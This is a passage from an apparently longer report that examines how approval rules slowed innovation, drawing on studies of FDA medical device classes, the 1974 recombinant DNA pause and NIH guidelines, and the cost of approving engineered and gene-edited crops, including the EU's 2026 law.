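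These increases imply that the Class III rules had slowed progress by a factor of 2.4 measured by patents, or 4.2 measured by submissions. Both factors are relative to the Class II rules, so they leave out any delay those milder rules caused. Submissions jumped as soon as the rules changed, too soon for new research to be the cause. Rogers suggests that companies brought out products they had shelved because of the cost of approval, and devices they were already selling in Europe. Patents rose gradually and stayed high, as they would if companies had started new research. They are probably the better measure of the pace of invention, although many patents never lead to a product.

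The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 20 to 260 percent. In one robustness check, Rogers compared proportional changes instead of absolute ones. With the matched devices, this implies a slowdown factor of only 1.8 for patents but 5.9 for submissions. The patent range of 1.8 to 2.4 is close to the 1.8 to 2.3 that Grabowski and colleagues' study implies for drugs. The two studies measure different things against different baselines, so the agreement is partly luck, but it makes a factor of around two for strict approval easier to believe.

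Submissions grew fastest in percentage terms among companies with little experience of the FDA, rising by about 850 percent in the least experienced quarter of companies and by about 50 percent among the most experienced. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 percent. Some of these might have been subsidiaries that large companies set up to look like newcomers, so Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary. The strict rules seem to have worked largely by keeping companies from starting projects, especially companies that would have had to learn the process from scratch.

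The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. Before the change, a newcomer submitted a device of a given type about once every fourteen years. A 600 percent increase means one newcomer every two years. Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* gives the absolute numbers from an earlier version of the study, which found 15 more patents a year from a base of 8, and 2.3 more new devices a year from a base of 0.5. The December 2025 version found 11.6 more patents a year from a base of about 8, and 3 more devices a year from a base of about 1. The basic finding stayed the same, but the percentage increase for devices fell from 460 to about 315, mainly because the base rose from 0.5 to about 1 device a year.

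Fiedler, who studies health policy at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the results apply to Class III devices in general. The FDA picked these types because it had come to think that milder rules would keep them safe, so they differed from the devices it left in Class III. The types it picked were also all established technologies. Rogers acknowledges both limits and says his estimates apply to lower-risk devices within each class. The estimates therefore describe the effects of relaxing rules for technologies the regulator already understands.

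The evidence on safety after these moves is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that severe adverse events do not increase, but in the tables, reported hospitalisations rose by about 3 a year per device type, from a base of 0.25. The increase was similar against all three comparison groups but statistically significant only against the matched one. Rogers's slides for an earlier version used the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety". The devices did not necessarily become more dangerous, because more patients were probably using them. Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to insurance records of how often doctors used them, which was too few to correct for this and determine whether each use became riskier.

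### From Class II to Class I

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA exempted many Class II devices, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from the requirement to show equivalence, mostly because Congress wanted it to concentrate on riskier products. The table compares the results for these devices with those for the more strictly regulated devices, using matched controls. Class I manufacturers don't have to submit their devices to the FDA, so the table omits the two measures based on FDA submissions for this group.

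| Measure, per device type | Before, Class III to II | Change | Before, Class II to I | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents a year | 8.3 | +141% | 16.5 | +62%, not significant |
| New firms filing patents a year | 3.9 | +164% | 7.5 | +72% |
| Devices submitted a year | 0.95 | +316% | no data | no data |
| Firms new to the FDA a year | 0.07 | +600% | no data | no data |

The effect on innovation was smaller, probably partly because Class II devices had rarely needed a large trial, so the FDA removed a smaller obstacle. There was also less to invent. Much of the growth in patents for these devices was in connectors and modular parts, while the former Class III devices saw more work on catheters and coatings. Competition seems to have lowered prices instead. Payments for outpatient procedures that used the newly exempt devices fell by roughly 30 percent relative to other procedures, whereas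 the move from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on prices.

Legal liability may be a third reason. In the early 1990s, American courts often ruled that FDA clearance protected makers of Class II devices from lawsuits by injured patients. Makers of Class I devices had no such protection, so a company whose product moved from Class II to Class I no longer had to wait for the FDA but was more exposed to lawsuits.

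Rogers thinks this threat also made the devices safer. Reported deaths and hospitalisations fell after the FDA dropped the requirement, and in a given year, twice as many device types had a patent that mentioned safety. Large companies made the biggest improvements. This fits the liability explanation, because a large company can be made to pay all the damages a court awards, while a small one can go bankrupt and leave most of them unpaid.

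Rogers also looked at more than 200 device types that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015, most of which had no legal protection to lose. Serious events did not change, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, compared with a statistically insignificant increase of about 14 percent in the 1990s. Both 2015 results are what one would expect if liability had improved safety and held back innovation in the earlier cases. One problem with this explanation is that the Supreme Court had already weakened the protection for Class II devices in 1996, so the companies whose devices the FDA released in 1998 may have had little protection left to lose.

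Fiedler found a more basic problem with the safety figures. The FDA's database of injury reports began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the agency was lowering requirements for the first of these devices. Hospitalisations appear to have fallen by 1.8 a year per device type, but they started at only 0.14. Since a count cannot fall below zero, most of the estimated fall must come from a surge of reports about the comparison devices. If new reporting rules caused that surge, and the two groups differed in how many incidents had previously gone unrecorded, the comparison could be badly wrong.

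Rogers has since answered this objection in part. Serious events also fell when he left out manufacturers' reports, and when he divided events by the number of procedures for the 15 device types where he could. Recalls, which the FDA records separately, were eventually about half as common as for the matched devices. Together these checks make a real improvement in safety likely, but they don't show that the estimate of its size is right. Evidence that hospital beds are safe without FDA clearance also tells us little about heart valves.

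### The first device of its kind

The FDA was already familiar with all these devices when it relaxed the rules. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School, examines devices that were new to the agency. It uses about three decades of approval times for high-risk devices to compare the first device of each new kind with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months longer in the approval process, or 34 percent, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

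Stern found that approval times had little to do with technical novelty, which suggests that the delays weren't mainly due to the FDA needing more time to understand unfamiliar technology. One of her examples, described in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is the implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in a new regulatory category, and these took longer to approve even though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for fifteen years.

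Unclear requirements explained more of the delay. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, companies did not know which data to collect, and the FDA did not know how to judge different kinds of study. Devices vary so much, from pacemakers to breast implants, that general rules for testing them are hard to write. When the agency published guidelines for nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The reduction varied from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery.

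Guidelines may explain only part of the time saved. The FDA probably publishes them after it has seen several applications, when its staff would have become faster anyway. But the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone doesn't remove the delay, so at least part of the time saved probably came from telling companies what to prove. A pioneer can't benefit from guidelines that the FDA writes only after reviewing its device. This may be why Stern suggests, according to Smith School of Business, that companies help the agency develop standards before they apply.

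The delay also affects which companies are willing to enter a new device market first. Small firms were less likely to do so, and made up only 7 to 17 percent of these pioneers according to FDAnews, compared with 36 to 55 percent in the drug industry. Large and small device companies face the same extra months, but a small company may run out of money while it waits. Stern's average delay does not count the devices that such companies never submit.

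### Stents in Europe and the United States

A long approval process may still be worthwhile if doctors learn enough from the tests. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of a longer process for coronary stents sold between 2004 and 2013. A company could sell a stent in Europe once a private certification body had accepted that it was safe and performed as intended. To sell it in the United States, the company generally also had to prove to the FDA, in a larger trial, that the stent was effective.

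On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stent models, and American doctors among 11. Models that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe, or seventeen months later if they were the more advanced, drug-coated kind. About 81 percent of the models on sale in Europe never reached the United States, but they accounted for only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors implanted.

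American doctors knew more about the stents available to them. The median stent entering the American market had been tested in trials with 1,313 patients over 28 months. In Europe the medians were 280 patients and 19 months, counting only the one-fifth of stents for which a published trial could be found. Follow-up typically lasted twelve months in both regions. The American trials took longer mainly because companies had to recruit more patients.

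Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the extra information by comparing stents already on sale in Europe, some of which were also in American trials. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups. As the trials went on, European doctors' use of the tested stents increased and became steadier. Their use of the other stents showed neither change, although they were gaining experience with those too. Doctors apparently learned a good deal from trials and almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody in Europe was systematically recording which stent each patient received and what happened next.

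The economists then built a model of the market to find the best length of trial. In the model, each extra month of testing makes doctors more certain of a stent's quality, so they choose better and use stents more. It also delays patients' access to the stent by a month and costs the company $1.6 million, which may keep the company out of the market. For each possible length of trial, the economists added up the benefits to patients and companies and subtracted the costs.

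Total benefits were highest with trials 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. The American lag of 10 to 17 months was close to this, so Grennan and Town conclude that the FDA's policy on stents was about right and Europe's was too lax. They estimate that more testing could have raised Europe's total benefits by 4 to 6 percent. But Europe was learning from the American trials without paying for them. Allowing for this reduces the possible gain to 1 to 3 percent and makes Europe's policy look more reasonable. If the United States had stopped requiring the extra tests, European patients and companies would have lost about 6 percent.

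In the model, the number of new products is also a poor guide to whether a rule is worthwhile. With twelve extra months of testing, 76 new stents would enter the market over ten years if no company dropped out because of the cost. If every company that expected to lose money dropped out, only 32 would enter, a slowdown by a factor of 2.4, much like the one Rogers found with patents. Yet total benefits would still be higher than under the European rules, because the first stents to disappear would mostly be the worse ones and doctors would know more about the rest.

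This conclusion depends on a model that takes the supply of new stents as given, so it leaves out stents that companies would never have invented under stricter rules. Peltzman's objection to drug regulation was mostly about such losses. A comparison with Europe also can't show the value of basic safety testing, since both regions required it. If trials had cost five times as much, the total gain from extra testing would have disappeared in the version of the model where unprofitable companies drop out. Still, Grennan and Town measured a benefit that studies of patents and product counts leave out.

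The United States still receives many devices later than other countries. Of the 230 high-risk devices in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, companies launched 184 in another country first. Europe has meanwhile tightened its rules, which has caused delays. According to the review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence that these delays reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports until recently.

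### Mature and novel technologies

Rogers found that milder rules more than doubled patenting, while Grennan and Town found that strict ones did more good than harm. These results are compatible, because the value of a test depends on how much remains to be learned. The FDA had collected evidence about contact lenses for a decade before it moved them to Class II, whereas a new stent might turn out much better or worse than its maker expected. In Grennan and Town's model, halving the initial uncertainty about a stent's quality makes extra testing almost worthless, while doubling it raises the best length of the additional trials to about 19 months.

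Rogers tried to find the age at which a device becomes familiar enough for milder rules. Among devices that moved from Class III to Class II, the share of injury reports that were serious tended to rise after the change if the device was young and to fall if it was old. The estimated dividing line was about 30 years after a device's introduction, compared with 63 years for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Both figures are rough, because the first is based on fewer than thirty device types and Rogers used a language model to date many of the devices in the second group. It is plausible that milder rules are safer for older devices, but regulators shouldn't assume that a device is safe because it was introduced 30 years ago.

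After devices left Class III, patents increased most for the newer ones. So the devices whose innovation stood to gain most from milder rules were also those for which the rules were most likely to be preventing harm. But novelty can also be a reason for less testing. When Grennan and Town considered a hypothetical market with no stents on sale at the start, the best length of extra testing fell from 16 or 17 months to 7 or 8, because patients without a good alternative lose more by waiting.

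Clear standards can reduce this conflict, since they save time without lowering safety. They may also explain part of the effect Rogers measured. When the FDA moved a device out of Class III, it typically replaced the full approval process with published requirements for that type of device, so companies got clearer rules as well as looser ones. His study can't separate the two effects, but Stern's findings suggest that clarity alone could save about half a year. Regulators can't always set clear standards early, however. FDA records on devices that block blood vessels to stop bleeding show that the agency once had too little clinical evidence to set performance standards for them, and needed decades of experience before it could.

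Checks after sale could also replace some of the testing beforehand. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, stents would need no additional testing before sale and total benefits would rise by up to 18 percent. Liability can have a similar effect if courts can trace an injury to a product and the company can pay. Both work only if harm is visible and limited enough to correct afterwards. They are less reliable for a new implant than for hospital beds, and less reliable still for AI systems in a takeoff, where each generation may be the first of its kind and the next may arrive before anyone has finished learning from the last.

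## Genetic engineering: a short research pause and long approval of crops

Scientists and governments have restricted both research and products in genetic engineering, whereas approval rules for drugs and devices leave most laboratory research alone. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this work, issued rules for carrying them out, which it relaxed within a few years. Crops made with the same techniques later became subject to their own approval rules, and bringing one to market now takes longer than it did in 2011.

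### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out the standard method in 1973. Scientists use enzymes to cut out a gene and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and sometimes also makes the protein that the gene encodes. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread.

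The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already shelved an experiment for this reason. He had planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus with genes that can cause tumours, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. A colleague talked him out of it in 1971, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Robert Cook-Deegan's history for a US bioethics commission. Three years later Berg chaired a committee that called for wider restraint in a letter to the journal Science. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

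The committee asked only that researchers think carefully before experimenting with ordinary animal genes. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had data on the hazards. Berg later pointed out in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that people call the letter a moratorium, although the committee had never thought every experiment was dangerous.

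The pause seems to have lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict conditions. On the day the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines followed in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Scott Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes a two-year moratorium that ended only with these guidelines. But Johnson, in a paper on recombinant insulin, recalls that his own organisation halted work until after Asilomar, and Cook-Deegan also dates the end of the voluntary pause to that meeting. Some laboratories may still have waited for the full guidelines.

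A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much the pause slowed research. About five years passed between Cohen and Boyer's work in 1973 and the first human insulin made by bacteria in 1978. If the pause had delayed that line of research by the full seven months, it would have taken 53 months without the pause instead of 60, a slowdown factor of 1.13. If all work had stopped for 23 months, the factor would have been 1.6.

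Much work continued during these years. Teams at Harvard and at Cambridge in England developed fast ways to read the order of the chemical letters in DNA, and the Harvard method cut the time needed roughly tenfold. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Har Gobind Khorana's group assembled an artificial gene from ordinary chemicals, a project that had taken 24 researchers nine years. Scientists would probably have made these advances without the pause too. But the insulin projects depended on these advances and would probably have spent part of the seven months waiting for them anyway, so the true factor for insulin is likely below 1.13.

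Nobody is known to have broken the voluntary pause. This may be partly because the leading laboratories did not fall behind one another by pausing, since Cohen and Boyer themselves signed the letter. The pause was also narrow, and the signatories had asked for a meeting early the following year to decide what should come next. Cook-Deegan thinks that researchers complied at first because they were worried, and later because they understood that a breach could make the public distrust the whole field.

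### The NIH guidelines

The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, P3 required negative air pressure so that air leaks in, not out, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as in laboratories that handle the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required weakening the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required testing its safety by feeding it to animals.

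Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research and passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other places imposed local moratoria. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. When an environmental group found that a form was missing for experiments by Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School, the NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators eventually concluded that he had complied with the safety rules. The guidelines did not formally cover privately funded laboratories, but Cook-Deegan reports that these laboratories followed them voluntarily.

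The NIH amended the guidelines through a procedure they included. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, recalls the major revision of December 1978, which ended a long struggle. A chapter of his memoirs dates the "winding down" to 1979–81. Johnson attributes the worldwide relaxation to practical experience and to advice from experts in infectious disease, few of whom had joined the molecular biologists at Asilomar. Scientists and companies were also impatient, and the histories don't separate that pressure from the growing evidence that the hazard was small. The evidence would probably have been enough on its own, since by most accounts the experiments had turned out to be much safer than people feared.

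### The race for insulin

The race to make human insulin was the hardest test of the guidelines. At the time, people with diabetes used insulin from animals. Three groups competed: one led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard, one led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech, a start-up that Boyer, also at UCSF, had founded with a venture capitalist.

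The first breach of the guidelines happened at UCSF, in work on the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but researchers could not use it until the NIH's director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard of the approval by telephone and used the plasmid, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were different. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, did the same with the gene for rat growth hormone. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid had not yet been certified. On 2 March he confirmed that the experiment had worked, and on 19 March, after Rutter had spoken to the NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria.

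After the NIH certified another plasmid on 18 April, Ullrich repeated the experiment with it, and UCSF announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. Science broke the story in September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar work. Official investigations led to no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on the investigations' findings.

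Waiting for a certified plasmid delayed UCSF by less than twelve weeks, counting from the first success to the announcement. The wait probably made nobody safer, because the replacement was technically inferior to and less safe than the forbidden plasmid, pBR322, which the NIH certified that July. The episode is mixed evidence about compliance. Under intense competition, two researchers used a forbidden plasmid, and the public found out months later from a journalist. But the laboratory destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work, even though a rival was close behind.

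The rules had a much larger effect once the groups moved from rat DNA to human DNA. The NIH required P4 containment for experiments with natural human DNA, and almost all the laboratories that offered it belonged to military biological warfare programmes. Gilbert's group had to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich went to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, because French containment rules were slightly looser. He failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey.

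Genentech stayed in California and worked in a leased warehouse. It had chosen to build the human gene from chemicals, as Khorana had done, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. This exemption made some sense, because Berg's committee had worried that animal DNA might carry stretches of tumour virus into bacteria, and a gene built from chemicals does not contain any. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist under contract to Genentech, had cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. In August 1977 his team and Boyer's got bacteria to produce somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin, and in 1978 Genentech became the first to make human insulin. As late as 1977, the president of Cetus, an older biotechnology company, had predicted that this was at least five years away.

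Genentech might have won even if all three groups had faced the same rules. Scott Stern thinks it succeeded mainly because it pursued a single product, while university laboratories also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. The academics preferred natural DNA because it could teach them more about how genes work. Still, the containment rule sent two of the three groups abroad, while the third could continue at home. The rule held back one method of making insulin considerably, but it probably delayed insulin itself very little because another method was exempt and ready to use. A strict rule with an exemption like this can greatly hinder some researchers while hardly slowing the technology.

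Researchers kept to the guidelines partly because the guidelines were flexible. Cook-Deegan knows of only two real breaches, the one at UCSF and a deliberate one in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan believes researchers would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically dubious. He compares the pause to a few laps under a caution flag, which racing drivers accept much more readily than a permanent limit on the engine.

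### The cost of approving a crop

Engineered crops did get something like a permanent limit. Farmers first planted them on a large scale in 1996. Before a company can sell a new trait, such as resistance to an insect, it usually needs approval from each country that will grow the crop and each major importing country. Regulators ask for evidence that the food is safe and the plant won't harm the environment, including field trials and tests on rats, poultry and insects.

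The best-known figures come from two surveys of the largest developers. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six companies in 2011, and its successor in this work, AgbioInvestor, surveyed four in 2022. Both asked about traits approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five. The table combines figures from ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011), AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) and Phillips and Williams's *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (2023).

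| Average per trait | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulation's share of cost | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| Cost of regulation | $35 million | $43 million |
| Time from discovery to launch | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Regulation's share of time | 36.7% | 51.1% |

The total cost fell by $21 million because companies spent less on everything except regulation. The time to market rose by more than three years. AgroPages describes the growth in the regulatory phase as "almost 140%", which looks like a mistake, since regulation's share rose from 36.7 percent to 51.1 percent, an increase of 39 percent.

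If regulation accounts for 51.1 percent of the time, and companies would do none of this testing without it, the slowdown factor for a single trait is 1 / (1 − 0.511), or about 2.0. That is close to the estimates for drugs and devices, but it is shaky because the stages of development overlap. In the 2011 survey, the stages add up to 19.5 years, although a trait took only 13.1 years to reach the market, and the 36.7 percent is a share of the 19.5 years. The two regulatory stages took 7.2 years in total. If they began only after all the other work was done, a trait would have taken 5.9 years without them, a factor of 2.2. If instead the other stages did not overlap with one another, they alone would have taken 12.3 years, a factor of less than 1.1.

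The industry's trade association, CropLife International, commissioned both surveys, and the industry had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive. Phillips and Williams provide a partial check with 49 estimates they collected of the cost of approving one trait in one country, for maize, cotton and soybeans. The average was $7.8 million. For seven countries that comes to about $55 million, more than the industry reported in 2011. They see this as a sign that the academic and industry figures roughly agree, especially since companies can reuse tests across countries.

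The agreement is weaker than it looks because 36 of the 49 listed estimates are the upper and lower ends of ranges from a single 2007 study, which relied partly on data from developers and gave nearly the same range for every country. Those 36 estimates average about $10 million, while the other 13, mostly for developing countries, average $0.9 million. Approval in a major market probably costs millions of dollars, but the academic evidence is not independent enough to confirm the industry's total.

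Delays in approval seem to cost society more than the testing itself. Phillips and Williams summarise a study of four crops in the Philippines, in which quadrupling the direct cost of approval lowered the value of a new trait by at most 7 percent. A three-year delay lowered it by 34 percent for an insect-resistant rice and 93 percent for a virus-resistant tomato. Another study found that a two-year delay in approving insect-resistant cotton in India cost farmers more than $100 million.

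Approval has slowed even in the United States, despite its reputation for being permissive. *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Smart, 2022) examines American approvals from 1988 to 2015 and European ones from 1996 to 2015, separating the field trials from the official decision. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) reports that an earlier version of this work found that delays in the United States had come to exceed those in the European Union. Later American applications took 1,146 days longer than those filed before 1997, mostly because the official decision took longer, not the trials. This supports the industry's claim that approval has slowed, using evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report.

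The delays have continued. The US Department of Agriculture completed 30 full reviews between 2015 and 2025, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations*. The department finished none of them within the legal limit of about six months, and only eight within twice that limit. It decided on two maize traits submitted in 2020, one in 2023 and the other in 2025.

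### Few crops, few traits, few firms

Approval costs also seem to have changed what companies develop. By 2019 farmers were growing engineered crops on 190 million hectares, and more than 98 percent of that area was maize, soybeans, cotton and canola, according to *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* by Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth. Nearly all of these plants tolerate a weedkiller, resist insects, or do both.

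The number of developers has shrunk too. Before 2000, public institutions developed an engineered flax at the University of Saskatchewan and an engineered papaya at the US Department of Agriculture. Canada's records list 147 plants with new traits, including some bred without genetic engineering. Multinational companies developed 89 percent of them, and public breeders developed one. The six companies in the 2011 survey have since merged into four. Regulators have approved even fewer engineered animals than crops. Scientists reported the first engineered livestock in 1985, but by late 2024 regulators worldwide had approved only two engineered animals for food, a fast-growing salmon and a pig that is less likely to cause allergic reactions.

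Lubieniechi and colleagues blame regulation for most of this. They cite an estimate that engineered crops have achieved only a third of what they might have under rules proportionate to their risks, which would be a larger effect than most studies find for drugs. But the estimate is weak evidence, because it concerns crops nobody developed and the researchers citing it argue for looser rules.

Regulators have explicitly rejected few crops, if any. For most of the missing projects, no company applied for approval. Phillips and Williams illustrate why with a company that earns $10 a year on each hectare planted with its seed. In at least 40 maize-growing countries, the company could not recover the lowest likely cost of approval within ten years, even if farmers adopted the seed unusually widely.

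But the same example also shows the importance of market size. A trait for soybeans can earn money on tens of millions of hectares, whereas a trait for papaya can't, so companies would have favoured the big crops under any rules. The effects of market size and regulation are hard to separate because approval costs roughly the same however much seed a company sells. A company could recover $43 million from a soybean trait but not from a papaya trait. Small markets explain which projects companies abandoned first, but they don't explain why public breeders who had once brought such crops to market largely stopped.

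Consumer rejection is another possible cause. *New Plant Engineering Techniques, R&D Investment, and International Trade* (Marette, Disdier and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of research investment in which reluctant consumers and regulators may keep sales of engineered foods low. A company that expects shoppers to avoid its product has little reason to develop it, whatever approval costs. This probably explains a good deal about fruit, vegetables and bread, but it explains less about the crops that succeeded, which people mostly feed to animals or spin into cloth.

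A later change in US rules helps to separate these causes. From 2020 until a court struck the change down in December 2024, the Department of Agriculture used a simpler procedure for engineered crops and reviewed them about twice as fast. According to the Breakthrough Institute, large companies made up a much smaller share of applicants under this procedure than under the older one. American consumers' views had not changed in the meantime, and the markets for small crops had not grown. The period was short, and large companies may have had fewer products ready. Still, the shift resembles what Rogers found for medical devices, where milder rules brought in companies with little experience of the FDA. Regulation probably accounts for much of the narrowing in the range of developers, and for a smaller part of the narrowing in the range of crops they choose.

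### Why Europe kept its rules

The European Union (EU) has been much stricter about growing engineered crops than about importing them. It approved an insect-resistant maize in 1998 and then stopped approving crops from 1999 to 2003. The World Trade Organization ruled this moratorium illegal, but under the system that replaced it, the EU has approved only one crop for cultivation, a potato that regulators had examined for 13 years. Its developer, BASF, withdrew it after two years of limited production.

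The main obstacle was political. Under the rules in force since 2004, the European Food Safety Authority first assesses each crop. Representatives of the member states then vote, and approval requires 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Smart describes the voting from 2003 to 2015 as "regulatory gridlock". Member states may also ban cultivation on their own territory, so a company that wins approval can still lose much of its market.

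European farmers had to compete with growers overseas who had access to the technology. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that crop productivity rose by 7 percent in the EU from 1995 to 2019, compared with 38 percent in the United States. They attribute the gap to the lack of new crop technology, though European and American farms also differ in other ways, such as their subsidies and pesticide rules. They also report that EU research on engineered crops fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2016.

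The rules survived this competition for more than two decades, probably in large part because of imports. Europe's livestock farmers feed their animals imported maize and soy, most of it engineered. Lubieniechi and colleagues find this ironic, but it also made the ban easier to keep, because the industry that would have suffered most without these crops could still get them. Other farmers' losses built up slowly, and no government faced a sudden crisis over them. Large developers could sell their seed in the Americas, so they had less reason to keep fighting the rules in Brussels.

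Most voters had little reason to want a change either. Food safety failures in the late 1990s and campaigns by environmental groups had turned many Europeans against engineered food. The engineered traits mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, so shoppers who refused the food gave up few benefits they could see.

### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing has led the EU to loosen part of its approval system. Older methods usually insert a gene from another species at a roughly random place. Newer tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often in a way that natural mutation could also have produced. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms still covers plants made with these newer methods.

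Beghin and colleagues estimated how much time and money that classification adds for a developer. In one of their three case studies, based on a survey of experts, research and development take three years and $6.5 million whether regulators treat the edited plant as conventional or as genetically modified. Approval and launch add two years and $4 million if it is treated as conventional, and eight years and $14 million if it is treated as genetically modified. The stricter classification therefore lengthens the whole project from 5 years to 11, a slowdown factor of 2.2.

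The economists then discounted future costs and revenues at 4 percent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less. Across the three cases, the stricter rules made a project 63 to 76 percent more expensive and multiplied the annual revenue it needed to break even by about 2.5 to 2.8. In the case based on the survey, break-even revenue rose from $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year. Any project expected to earn between those amounts would go ahead only under the less strict rules.

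Consumers, not regulators, account for part of that gap. In the model for the expert survey, the launch of a crop that counts as genetically modified takes two years longer because buyers are wary, and farmers also adopt the crop more slowly. The experts also disagreed widely about costs. The comparison is still useful because the plant is the same in both cases and only its legal status differs.

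The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), a law adopted on 17 June 2026, divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. Once the authorities have verified this, the rules for genetically modified organisms no longer apply, although breeders must label the seed and organic farmers cannot use it. Category 2 covers plants with more complex edits, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states can still ban their cultivation. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the older law on genetically modified organisms.

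Competition was one of the stated reasons for the change. When the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in April 2026, it said it wanted a level playing field for European producers and less dependence on other countries, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). The old law had also become hard to enforce, because laboratories can't distinguish some edited plants from natural mutants. And the Commission had concluded in 2021 that the full approval procedure could be disproportionate for edited plants, given how much scientists already knew about their safety. It is hard to say how much competition would have achieved on its own. Competition has been just as strong for plants with foreign genes, which laboratories can usually detect, but the rules for those plants remain.

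Consumer and environmental groups opposed the law. Safe Food Advocacy Europe complained that nobody would be able to detect or trace category 1 plants, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). Other critics fear that edited plants will contaminate organic crops and that patents will strengthen the large seed companies.

The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the European Commission will keep treating all edited plants as genetically modified. The old rules will therefore have covered even simple edits for ten years after the court's ruling. The new law also excludes from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide, the two kinds of trait that dominate engineered crops in the rest of the world.

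## When competition weakened approval rules and when it did not

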